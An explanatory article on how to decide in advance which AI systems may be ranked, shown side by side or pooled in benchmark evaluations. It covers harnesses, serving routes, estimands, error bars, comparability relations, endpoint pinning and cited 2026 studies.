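# Deciding in advance which AI systems may be compared and pooled in an evaluation

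## What it means to compare or pool AI systems

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers, academic groups, government institutes and independent testers run AI systems on benchmarks and publish the scores, usually in a table that ranks models by score. Companies use these tables to choose products, and researchers and regulators use them to judge how far AI has come. Readers who treat the top-ranked model as the best system assume that the scores measure the same kind of thing, under conditions that match in every way that matters. Averaging several models' scores rests on the assumption that the average is meaningful. Evaluators can examine both assumptions before running any tasks, but there are few settled rules for doing so. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance for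 benchmark evaluations. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### From a task to a published score

GPQA-Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. An evaluator still has to write a prompt template, the wording that surrounds each question and tells the model how to answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, describes four public implementations of the test in *Why benchmarking is hard*. They differ in their prompt wording, in the general instruction before the question, and in the default temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words and ranges from 0 to 1 across the four. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, its average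 scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

The evaluator then sends the wrapped question to an endpoint, which consists of an address and a model name. The name may refer to a snapshot, one dated version that the developer is supposed to leave unchanged, or to whatever version the developer currently prefers. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), several companies may host them, each with its own software and numerical precision. The combination of endpoint, host, software and precision is the serving route. Faults in the route can look like a lack of ability in the model. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers off early, and one host, reached through an intermediary, that never received the setting for reasoning effort (how much intermediate work the model does before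 it answers), so the model scored the same at all three levels.

After the model answers, software must find the chosen letter or number in the text, mark it, and combine the marks. This stage can distort scores more than the prompt can. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports four ways of scoring the same weights on the same questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%. It looked up the probability of each answer letter at the first position of the model's reply, a method that did not suit the conversational format.

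Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole chain as a nested function:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here D is the dataset, P the prompt, I the procedure for running the model m, E the extraction and marking of answers, and A the rule that combines the marks. The model is only one of these six components. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, one benchmark's software cut off each model's output at the first line break. One model began its reasoning with a line break, so it returned nothing. Fixing the fault raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Such cases are extreme, and swapping one answer extractor for another changed the median affected model's score by 1.3 points. But when the team applied one standard procedure, nine of ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

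The harness is the software that presents tasks, passes messages and tools back and forth, and collects the answers. For a quiz, it is simple. For an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, the harness also determines which tools are available, what information from earlier steps remains available to the model, and when to retry or give up. Many authors call this part of the harness the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that a system must fix, Epoch AI estimates that switching the scaffold changes the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

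Elicitation covers everything an evaluator does to draw performance out of a system, including the choice of prompts, tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts and how to manage context. In closed elicitation, the evaluator uses the same fixed procedure for every system. In open elicitation, the developer or the evaluator chooses the procedure they think suits each system best, within stated limits. The number of attempts alone can change scores substantially. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) reanalysed public results from tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and found that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points.

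The system under test is everything that produced the score. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a protocol for testing business systems, defines it by eight parts: model, serving route, precision, reasoning effort, limits (on length, images and tool calls), tools, required output format, and harness. According to the paper, when a developer keeps the weights private, no evaluator controls the route, precision and limits together, so the model alone cannot be scored. Some systems contain more than one model. A routed system uses a rule or a learned selector to send each request to one of several models. An application is a product built on one or more models, with its own prompts, tools, filters and memory.

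### What a difference in scores is made of

Suppose two invented models, Alder and Birch, have each attempted the same 400 programming tasks. Alder scored 70% with a harness that lets the model run tests and try again. Birch scored 64% with a plainer harness. A table that lists only model names shows Alder six points ahead. An evaluator then runs the two missing combinations, Alder with the plainer harness and Birch with the one Alder used.

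| | Harness with retries | Plain harness |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70% (published) | 61% |
| Birch | 71% | 64% (published) |

Birch is ahead in both columns. Alder's published lead of six points combined the effects of two differences that pulled in opposite directions, and the two published numbers were not enough to separate them. Even with all four numbers, the split depends on the order of the swaps. Swapping the model first and then the harness attributes −1 point of Alder's lead to the model and +7 to the harness. Swapping the harness first attributes −3 to the model and +9 to the harness. The order matters because retries add nine points to Alder's score and only seven to Birch's, which statisticians call an interaction. With five or six differences between two systems, as is common, separating the effects quickly gets harder.

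The tested factor is the one thing meant to differ between the systems. The fixed context is everything that must match before anyone can attribute a difference in scores to the tested factor. In the published pair, the model was supposed to be the tested factor, but the harness, which belonged in the fixed context, differed.

Published results show the same pattern as the invented example. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The scores of six leading models with the standardised harness spanned only 4.9 points. This result for one model on one benchmark is enough to show that a gap of a few points between two agents with different harnesses cannot settle which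 model is better. It is weak support for the paper's broader thesis that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two remedies. Evaluators can run all models in one harness, which gives a ranking valid for that harness, or run every model in several harnesses and report how the ranking changes.

### The estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that an evaluation is meant to estimate. "How good Alder is at programming" is too vague to be one. A usable estimand is the share of tasks of this kind that Alder solves in one attempt, at this endpoint and reasoning effort, with the plain harness, as marked by the benchmark's tests. Each phrase rules out some other number that an evaluator could have reported as Alder's programming ability. The date also belongs in the estimand, since a benchmark result is an observation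 that a model, an instrument and a protocol generate at a particular time (*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, 2026).

The wording of a comparison can change which system ranks higher, as task weighting shows. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, some of which supply far more tasks than others. Counting every task equally, Huang gives 79.2% for a submission built on Claude 4.5 Opus and 78.8% for one built on Doubao-Seed-Code. Counting every project equally reverses the order, with 76.8% for the Claude submission and 78.0% for the Doubao one. Both weightings are legitimate because they answer different questions, but the uncertainty in both results is too wide for either order to be secure.

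A comparison also depends on which questions it is meant to cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions the set might have come from. The two estimates are similar but their uncertainty differs, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

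### How much of a score is luck

If a system answers 280 of 400 questions correctly, it scores 70%. A fresh draw of 400 similar questions would have produced a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For answers marked right or wrong, with a share p correct out of n independent questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.70 × 0.30/400) ≈ 0.023

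or about 2.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 65.5% to 74.5%. If the evaluator repeated the exercise many times with new questions, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the system's score on the whole population of such questions. This is uncertainty about generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the 400 questions are the entire target, and only the variation between repeated answers to them remains.

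The difference between two systems' scores is less certain than either score. Birch's published 64% has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the evaluator treats the two results as unrelated, the six-point gap has a standard error of √(2.3² + 2.4²), or 3.3 points, and its interval runs from about −0.5 to 12.5, which includes zero. Because both systems faced the same tasks, the evaluator can estimate the gap more precisely by comparing them task by task. If their results correlate at 0.5 (they tend to fail on the same tasks), Miller's formula for paired results reduces the standard error to about 2.3 points, and the interval then runs from about 1.4 to 10.6, which excludes zero.

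The conclusion that Alder is the better model would still be false. The interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks were sampled, but not for the effect of the harness. With 40,000 tasks, the interval would be ten times narrower, but the gap would still be wrongly attributed to the model.

Intervals can also be too narrow for the uncertainty they are meant to cover. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, and these provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated questions. On a reading test called DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating questions as independent. Answers also vary between runs. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

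### Four decisions behind one table

To rank two systems is to claim that one has the higher value of a stated estimand. The claim requires a tested factor and a fixed context that was actually the same for both systems. A comparison class is a set of systems in which any two may be ranked this way under the stated rules. If the question is about models, Alder and Birch in the retry harness belong to one class, but the two published results do not. If a buyer asks which of two complete packages solves more of the tasks, the tested factor is the package. The published pair may then be ranked, provided the tasks, the marking and any agreed limits on cost or attempts were the same.

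Even when systems may be compared, the data may not support ranking them. Huang compared the ten highest-scoring submissions on SWE-bench Verified, which form 45 pairs. The analysis weighted the projects equally and required a winner to lead by at least two points, with an interval that excluded zero. Five pairs had a stable winner. In 39, the data were too imprecise or the gap was too small, and in one, the result depended on how the projects were weighted. Stenstrom and colleagues deal with this problem by reporting groups of systems that their test cannot separate, instead of individual ranks.

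Showing two systems side by side is a weaker claim than ranking them. The evaluator reports both scores and the conditions under which each was measured, without saying which system is better. This suits a pairing such as an application with undisclosed prompts and a model tested without an application around it, if readers need a rough idea of what each can do. Layout matters because sorting a table by score ranks the systems, regardless of the caption.

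Pooling combines results from several runs, endpoints, periods, benchmarks or systems into one number. Whether results can be pooled is a separate question from whether they can be ranked. Three repeat runs of Birch under unchanged conditions can be pooled, but ranking them against one another would be pointless. An evaluator may rank Alder and Birch when both run in the same harness, but their average of 70.5% doesn't describe any system that someone could use. Stenstrom and colleagues forbid pooling results from systems that differ only in serving route, because they define these as separate systems.

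Some results should be kept separate. When a benchmark's tasks change between versions, old and new scores need a demonstrated link to a common scale before they can be compared. Missing tasks can also rule out a comparison. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs, the Llama agent has no runs on one of four groups of tasks, so Huang treats a four-group comparison that includes it as unsupported, though the other three groups remain usable. A change of marker is as serious because it can change the ranking. In the same collection, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when human experts mark the runs, but GPT-4o ranks first when a GPT-4o-mini judge marks them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that marking should always be comparable, while how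 far to standardise the way systems produce their answers depends on the purpose.

### Why the decisions come before the scores

An evaluator who has already seen the four results for Alder and Birch could choose among several reasonable comparisons. She could compare each model in the harness its developer chose, because that is how people will use it, and Alder would win 70 to 64. She could compare each model's best result, because the question is what the models can do, and Birch would win 71 to 70. She could average over harnesses to be fair to both, and Birch would win by two points. If she already suspects that Alder is the stronger model, the first reason will seem the most sensible to her, even if she is honest. The more groupings she has to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them favours her conclusion by chance.

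If she had chosen before the runs, the scores could not have influenced her. Preregistration makes that order of events checkable by creating a dated, unalterable record of the evaluation plan before the results exist. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) says AI evaluation badly needs this because most of the criteria are in ordinary language and so are easy to reword afterwards. Its researchers locked predictions, prompts, pass criteria and marking scripts in a file before collecting any data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement. The researchers registered their protocol on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would qualify, and ran the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released after that date. They could not have seen that model's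 results before registering, because it had not been released.

An endpoint may disappear halfway through an evaluation, or a marking script may turn out to reject correct answers. The evaluator then has to depart from the plan and reports a deviation, stating what changed, the date, and the reason.

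## Turning the question into a list of permitted comparisons

An evaluator can decide in five steps which comparisons to allow. She writes down the question, names the tested factor, lists the fixed context, records the identity of every system, and then marks each pair of systems as "rank", "show side by side only" or "do not compare". There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n systems, so six systems give 15 pairs and eleven give 55, which is few enough to write out in full. The list takes longer to write than a general promise to "compare like with like", but with only that promise, people will argue over every awkward pair once the scores are in.

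### From the question to the fixed context

An evaluator can't tell from the question "Which of these systems is best at spreadsheets?" what is supposed to differ between the systems. "Which of these models solves more of our 200 spreadsheet tasks in one attempt, working in our harness?" is clearer. The model is the tested factor, and the tasks, the number of attempts and the harness belong in the fixed context. If the question is "Which of these products should the accounts department buy?", the whole product is the tested factor, so the harness may differ between products.

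The evaluator completes the fixed context by listing everything else that could change the score. Anything on the list that the question isn't about has to match across the systems being compared. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that searches technical documentation before it answers. One search method found 8% of the relevant passages and another found all of them. Comparing two chat models with different search methods would mostly measure the search, so they keep the search method the same when they vary the model. The list also has to cover the test itself: the version of the tasks, the marking, the number of attempts, the dates, and any limit on time or spending.

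The evaluator can't control some items, such as the precision at which a developer serves a model with private weights. If Alder, one of the two invented models from the previous section, has private weights, she can show it beside other models without ranking it. Or she can widen the tested factor and compare Alder as its developer serves it with Birch as a particular host serves it. Stenstrom and colleagues widened the tested factor in this way when they compared eleven systems. They kept the evaluator's tools, the output format and the harness the same, while model, serving route, precision and reasoning effort varied together. A gap between two of their systems therefore reflects the combined effect of those four factors.

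### The identity record

The evaluator needs the same facts about each system before she can check whether two systems match. Stenstrom and colleagues' eight-part definition of a system under test works well as a form for recording these facts. The right-hand column below shows invented entries for Birch at a commercial host. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

| Field | What the evaluator writes down | Example |
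|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and exact revision of the weights, or the dated snapshot | Birch, revision 7c41 |
| Serving route | The company running the model, any intermediary, and whether requests may fall back to another company | Host Q through an intermediary, fallback off |
| Precision | The number format in which the host runs the weights | 16-bit |
| Reasoning effort | The setting sent with every request | High |
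| Request limits | The longest input and output and the most images and tool calls that the route accepts | 200,000 tokens in, 32,768 out, 10 images, 12 tool calls |
| Tools | Version of each tool, and the host's software for reading tool calls | Spreadsheet reader 3.0; host's software undisclosed |
| Output contract | The format an answer must have, and who enforces it | Three named fields; host and evaluator both check |
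| Harness | Version of the evaluator's software, with its retry and time rules | Version 1.4, no retries |

The limits should come from a trial request, because hosts do not always deliver what they advertise. One host in the IB² study advertised outputs of up to 262,144 tokens but stopped at 32,768. The fallback entry matters because an intermediary that passes some requests to a second host changes the system partway through the run.

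Tool use depends on both the evaluator and the host. The evaluator supplies the spreadsheet reader, but the host's software has to recognise calls to it in the model's output. Stenstrom and colleagues encountered this problem when comparing two runs of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. The runs had the same precision, reasoning effort, request limits and output contract, but differed in route, harness version and the host's software for reading tool calls. Because three fields differed, they did not attribute the five-point gap between the runs to the route alone.

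Even the most thorough record omits details that can change a model's answers. A commercial host usually doesn't reveal which engine runs the weights, which template wraps the conversation, what hardware it uses, or which shortcuts it takes to save memory. Comparing records can therefore show that two systems differ, but not that they are the same.

An entry of "undisclosed" needs its own rule. If two developers both keep their precision private, their cells contain the same word, and software that only compares text will count them as a match. The evaluator can prevent this by numbering the entries (undisclosed-1, undisclosed-2), so that an unknown value never matches another system's. If precision is in the fixed context, the pair then fails. She can still move precision into the tested factor if she does so openly and for every pair on the list.

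For a system with several models, the definition requires a full record for each component and a rule, declared before the run, that assigns each part of the benchmark to one component. One of the eleven systems sent its text and tool tasks to GLM-5.2 and its visual tasks to GLM-5V-Turbo. A learned selector that chooses a component for each request does not meet this requirement, because nobody can write down its assignments in advance.

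### The comparability relation

With the records filled in, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding when two of them match. Grynets and colleagues, who work at the software company EPAM Systems, built a test bench that runs models inside three applications: the documentation chatbot, a tool that moves databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL, and an agent that handles support requests. They write their rule as a relation between two measured values, v₁ and v₂:

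v₁ ~ v₂ ⇔ σ₁ = σ₂ and κE(κ₁) = κE(κ₂) and d₁ = d₂

σ stands for the quantity measured, such as the share of tasks solved, d for the version of the dataset, and κ for the whole recorded configuration. The function κE removes the tested factor from κ and keeps everything that must stay constant, including the settings, the scoring procedure and the version of the software that computes the score. Two values are comparable if they measure the same quantity on the same data and agree on everything that κE keeps.

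When the model is the tested factor, the function κE removes the model names from the published results for Alder and Birch. This leaves "retry harness" for Alder and "plain harness" for Birch, so the two scores are not comparable. Birch's later run with retries also reduces to "retry harness", so the evaluator may rank it against Alder's published result.

If she had named the harness as the tested factor, κE would have removed the harness and kept the model. Alder with retries would then be comparable with Alder without them, and no longer with Birch. Each choice of tested factor gives a different relation over the same results, so Grynets and colleagues require the evaluator to declare it in advance. If she could choose it afterwards, she could make almost any pair comparable by removing whatever differed.

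Their software compares registered identifiers and version numbers, and warns users when they select results from different contexts. A new version of the scoring library starts a new comparison class even if it would have produced the same scores. This can be wasteful, but evaluators don't have to argue about whether each update mattered. The method misses changes that leave the identifiers the same. For example, if a developer alters a model without changing its name, the two versions will still count as a match.

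### When permitted pairs form clean classes

The relation consists entirely of equalities, so it has three properties: every result matches itself; if one result matches a second, the second matches the first; and if the second also matches a third, the first matches the third. A relation with these properties is called an equivalence relation, and it always divides a collection into groups that do not overlap, which here are the comparison classes. An evaluator who has put five systems in one class has permitted all ten pairs among them, so she can print the five as a ranked table without including a forbidden pair.

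Some reasonable-sounding rules lack the third property, such as one that allows a comparison whenever two systems differ in only one respect. Alder and Birch in the retry harness differ only in model, and Birch in the retry harness and Birch in the plain harness differ only in harness. But Alder in the retry harness and Birch in the plain harness, the original misleading pair, differ in both. The rule fails because the one difference it allows can change from pair to pair, so the evaluator has to name one tested factor for the whole list.

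A tolerance causes the same problem. Suppose a rule allows two systems to be compared only if their budgets differ by at most 10% of the smaller one, and three systems ran with budgets of $100, $109 and $118. The second budget is 9% above the first and the third is 8.3% above the second, so the rule allows both comparisons. But the third is 18% above the first, so those two systems can't be compared. The evaluator therefore can't rank all three in one table. If she reports that the first beats the second and the second beats the third, readers will conclude that the first beats the third, even though her rule forbids that comparison.

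The simplest fix is to give every system the same budget. If that is impossible, she can set budget bands in advance, say $90 to $109 and $110 to $129. These bands create separate classes, with the first two systems in one and the third in another, but the boundary is arbitrary, since budgets of $109 and $110 would fall into different classes. She could also admit every system whose budget is within 10% of a reference budget. With a reference of $109, all three systems fall into one class, but two members of that class can differ by much more than 10%. Or she can keep the original tolerance and publish comparisons only for the permitted pairs, with no overall ranking.

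Small corrections to a harness are common, and under exact matching each one would split a class. Stenstrom and colleagues found that some of their finished runs had used the previous version of their harness. They issued a signed statement listing what the two versions had in common, including the task text, tools, routes, budgets and scoring, and treated the versions as equivalent on that basis. The classes remain well defined because the test is still equality on every listed item. But the evaluator has to judge that nothing off the list affects the scores, and she should do so before she sees them.

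They allow no such judgement when adding results to an existing run. Their procedure turns the complete plan into a hash, a short code that changes if any detail of the plan changes, and admits new work only when the hash is identical. This test is stricter than comparability because the tested factor must match too. Unequal hashes therefore do not rule out ranking Alder and Birch, which need different plans to be two systems at all.

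### Six systems and fifteen pairs

Suppose an evaluator wants to test six AI systems, all invented for this example, on 200 spreadsheet tasks. Each task has a file, a written request and a figure to find.

| System | Model | Route and precision | Tools and harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder endpoint | Alder, a dated snapshot | Developer's; precision undisclosed | Evaluator's |
| Alder Chat, an application | The same snapshot | Developer's; precision undisclosed | The application's own |
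| Birch, own machines | Birch weights | Evaluator's machines; 16-bit | Evaluator's |
| Birch, hosted | The same weights | Commercial host; 16-bit | Evaluator's |
| Router | A selector picks one of three for each request | Varies with the model | Evaluator's |
| Agent product | Several, undisclosed | Undisclosed | The product's own |

Wherever the evaluator supplies the harness, she also sets the same reasoning effort, request limits and output contract.

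The first of her two questions is which served model solves the larger share of the tasks in her harness. She cannot control how the developer runs Alder, so the tested factor is the model together with its route and precision. Everything else in the identity record goes into the fixed context, along with the tasks, the marking and a rule of one attempt per task.

The second question is which package solves more of the tasks for at most a dollar each. The tested factor is now everything the user would deploy, including the harness. The fixed context shrinks to the tasks, the marking, one submitted answer per task, and the cost limit. A task counts as failed if it costs more than a dollar.

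She applies the same rule to both questions. If she knows what the tested factor is for each system, she ranks the pair when the fixed context matches, and shows it side by side when the tasks and marking match but something else in the fixed context differs or cannot be checked. She doesn't compare any other pair.

| Pair | Question 1: served model | Question 2: package under $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder endpoint and Alder Chat | Side by side | Rank |
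| Alder endpoint and Birch, own machines | Rank | Side by side |
| Alder endpoint and Birch, hosted | Rank | Rank |
| Alder endpoint and Router | Do not compare | Rank |
| Alder endpoint and Agent product | Do not compare | Rank |
| Alder Chat and Birch, own machines | Side by side | Side by side |
| Alder Chat and Birch, hosted | Side by side | Rank |
| Alder Chat and Router | Do not compare | Rank |
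| Alder Chat and Agent product | Do not compare | Rank |
| Birch, own machines and Birch, hosted | Rank | Side by side |
| Birch, own machines and Router | Do not compare | Side by side |
| Birch, own machines and Agent product | Do not compare | Side by side |
| Birch, hosted and Router | Do not compare | Rank |
| Birch, hosted and Agent product | Do not compare | Rank |
| Router and Agent product | Do not compare | Rank |

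The first question permits three rankings, all within the class containing the Alder endpoint and the two versions of Birch. Alder Chat runs a known model but adds its own prompts and tools, so it may be listed beside those three but not ranked. The Router and the Agent product are excluded because the question is about individual models and neither serves just one. Printing their scores in a table of models would encourage readers to treat them as models.

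Under the second question, the evaluator can rank all ten pairs among the five systems that bill by use. She cannot rank Birch on her own machines, because it generates no bill and its cost per task depends on how busy the machines are, so she cannot check it against the limit. Two pairs that she could rank under the first question can now only be shown side by side. Changing the question changes the verdict on 13 of the 15 pairs, although the systems and their records are the same.

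### Whether strict rules leave anything to compare

Anyone who applies these rules to scores already in print will soon run short of material. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from 30 organisations. Their website attaches a comparability signal to these results. To compute it, the site needs at least two reports of the same model on the same benchmark and metric. It flags them if

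(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the metric) > 0.05

The site runs this check across different setups from one reporting party and again across different parties. When it flags a result, it lists any recorded differences in setup. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The spread is 0.142 on a scale from 0 to 1, well over the threshold.

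Most published results cannot be checked across parties. Of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark in the collection, 98.2% had a score from only one party. A second party's score exists for the other 1.8%, or about 900. How often the parties disagree depends on what one counts. Reuel and colleagues flag disagreement in 7.2% of those combinations, but in 94 of the 181 groups (52%) where they had scores from several organisations on the same metric.

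Missing settings are an even more basic obstacle. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting from a short list, which for ordinary benchmarks contained only temperature and maximum output length. A reader who can find neither cannot expect to complete an eight-part identity record.

The signal is useful for finding trouble in published scores, but it cannot replace a rule made in advance, because it starts from the scores. Two reports can agree even though their setups differ, if the effects of those differences cancel out. A flag can also have a mundane explanation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 models range from one billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two scores may well belong to different models. In the samples Reuel and colleagues checked, their automatic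 name-matching was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. The 5% threshold is also the same for a test of 200 questions as for one of 10,000, although chance produces larger gaps on the smaller test.

These figures support the objection that if everything except the tested factor has to match, there will be nothing left to rank. This is largely correct for scores collected from other people's publications. An evaluator who runs the systems herself can fill in missing combinations, as with Alder and Birch. She can also ask a broader question, which permits more rankings. In the six-system example, asking whether the commercial host serves Birch as well as her own machines do would permit one ranking out of 15. The question about served models permits three, and the question about packages permits ten.

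She gives up knowing why one system scores higher than another. If hosted Birch scores below Birch on her own machines, with the rest of the record equal, she can attribute the difference to the host. But if the Agent product beats hosted Birch under the second question, the reason could be a better model, better tools, internal retries or a well-written prompt. A buyer may not care which it is, but a regulator who wants to know whether models themselves have become more capable does, and for that purpose the longer list of rankings is less useful than the short one.

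An effect isolated by a narrow question may not carry over to another setting. Grynets and colleagues tested one rewrite of the instructions for a task in which the model identifies what a user wants. It raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 in a second, and made no difference in a third. Each comparison can be sound within its own class and still be a poor guide to the next deployment. An evaluator who needs both to choose a product and to explain the results should write two questions, each with its own list of pairs, and expect the second to require extra runs, such as Birch inside the Agent product's harness if the vendor allows it.

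## Fixed endpoints, serving providers and unannounced changes

A list of permitted comparisons depends on identity records, and a record can go out of date during the run. The evaluator sends text to an address and receives text back, but another company controls most of what happens in between. If Alder's developer changes its serving software on the third day of a five-day evaluation, the evaluator will have results from two systems recorded under one name.

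### What a model name holds fixed

An alias such as "alder-latest" (an invented name) points to the developer's current version, so the model can change between two requests. A dated snapshot such as "alder-2026-05-26" is safer, but the developer's promise to leave it unchanged doesn't cover the machines and software that run the weights. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026), the weights behind an identifier stay fixed, but changes in the infrastructure may cause "minor differences in observable behavior".

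If the developer has released the weights, the evaluator can run them on her own machines and fix the weights file (by recording its hash), the software, the precision and the number of simultaneous requests. If she uses a commercial host to run the same weights, the host makes those choices.

Providers may ignore or reject the settings an evaluator sends. Zhu and Zhang tested request settings at several providers and found four cases in which the documentation was wrong. In one, the provider rejected a request because it included a setting that the documentation said would be ignored. In another, a documented limit on output length had no effect, and the model exceeded it 39-fold. One provider refused a temperature of zero, the usual choice for repeatable answers, and accepted only 0.6.

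### Pinning an endpoint and stopping on a mismatch

Pinning an endpoint means naming one version at one host and rejecting answers from anything else. The procedure below combines the entry checks of Stenstrom and colleagues with the logging that Zhu and Zhang used.

1. Request the most specific model name on offer, name the host, and turn off fallbacks to other hosts.
2. Write down the model name and host that every answer should carry. The returned name may legitimately differ from the requested one, for example when an alias comes back as a dated name.
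3. Before releasing any benchmark task, send trial requests as demanding as the hardest task, with as many images, as many tools and as long an answer.
4. Inspect a trial request as it leaves the machine, to confirm that every setting is really in it.
5. With each answer, save the returned model name and host, the time, the reason the model stopped, and the raw reply.
6. Compare the returned name and host with the expected ones before sending the next task. If either is different, missing or unreadable, stop the run.

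Zhu and Zhang learned the value of the fourth step from a failed run. Their software accepted an instruction to switch off the model's reasoning but never included it in the request. All 100 answers hit the length limit, and none was usable. A safeguard meant to keep test sessions at least two hours apart also failed. It could not read the labels of a new batch of requests, so it allowed every request, and two sessions ran less than 11 minutes apart before Zhu and Zhang noticed and abandoned the run. The last step includes the word "unreadable" because a check that cannot interpret its input should halt the run.

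Some hosts do not return every field. The evaluator will discover this in the trial requests and can then record that the check is unavailable at that host, so that a blank field is not counted as a match during the evaluation.

After a stop, she keeps the answers already collected as an incomplete run and starts again from the first task. If she let the new version finish the tasks, her score would come from a mix of versions that no customer could use. Stenstrom and colleagues do allow resending an identical request up to three times if the connection fails before any reply arrives.

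### One set of weights, three scores

The IB² study by Stenstrom and colleagues has the most striking published example of a route effect among the works discussed here. They tested eleven systems on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases, with 987 separate checks on the answers. A system's score, from 0 to 100, is the plain average of its scores on seven groups of tasks. Each system ran once, one task at a time.

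| System | Host | Score | Published tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 88.34 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 87.37 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 85.95 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | AkashML | 82.54 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 78.65 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 75.40 | 3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | DeepInfra | 73.66 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | Modal | 72.99 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | "Provider P" | 68.27 | 3 |
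| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Novita | 53.32 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 with GLM-5V-Turbo | Z.AI | 41.10 | 5 |

The team tried three hosts for Qwen3.6-27B and got three different scores, any of which could have been published under the model's name alone. All three hosts ran the same weights at the same 8-bit precision. The study's request contract, which lists what a route must be able to handle, includes 13 images in one request, a choice among 25 tools, and answers longer than 32,768 tokens. DeepInfra accepted at most four images, and the run there scored 26.12. CoreWeave stopped at 32,768 tokens despite advertising far more, and the run there scored 62.25. Provider P, the third host tried, met the whole contract, and the run there scored 68.27.

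The image limit explains only part of the 42-point gap between DeepInfra and Provider P. Images matter in two of the seven task groups, and if Provider P had scored zero in both, its total would have fallen by about 24 points. Something else about the DeepInfra route, or about that one run, must account for the rest. The six-point gap between CoreWeave and Provider P is harder to interpret because nobody repeated either run.

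The order of events also weakens the comparison. The first two runs took place on 24 and 26 July 2026, but the earliest record of the complete set of entry checks dates from 13 August. Stenstrom and colleagues therefore classed both routes as unfit after the scores existed, and they say so. In total, they replaced four runs with runs on other routes. The largest change was for Kimi K3, whose first run had unstable responses and scored 47.93 points below its replacement. None of their recorded reasons refers to a score, but all four replacements scored higher than the original runs, and all four involved open models. Running the checks before scoring avoids the suspicion that an evaluator looked for a fault because the score was low.

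A system can pass the checks and still break the format rules later. The GLM system passed all ten, but on 23 later occasions it surrounded a correctly formatted answer with extra prose, when the rules allowed only the answer in the final message. A company with less strict software could have used most of those replies.

Once a route has passed, its failures count towards the score. Kimi K3 lost seven tasks to failed connections. Repeating those requests would have raised its score from 72.99 to 76.93 and moved it from eighth place to sixth. The published score is suitable for a buyer, who would also experience failed connections, while a researcher interested in the weights would prefer the score after repeating the requests. Because this choice changes the ranking, evaluators should make it before the run.

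### Two endpoints and a vanishing tier

The other comparison of routes used a stronger model and found a smaller difference. Qwen3.8-27B scored 77.38 on a rented machine at RunPod and 82.54 at AkashML, in the two runs whose records differed in three fields. The difference is 5.16 points, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 10.60. Stenstrom and colleagues calculated the interval by redrawing the tasks at random 20,000 times and recomputing the difference each time, so it shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. With one run per endpoint, they could not measure how much a whole run's score might shift from one day to another.

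The higher score has another weakness. Two requests in the AkashML run failed and then succeeded when resent, but the log does not record which tasks they belonged to. If both had counted as failures, the score could have been as low as 79.68, which would cut the gap to 2.3 points.

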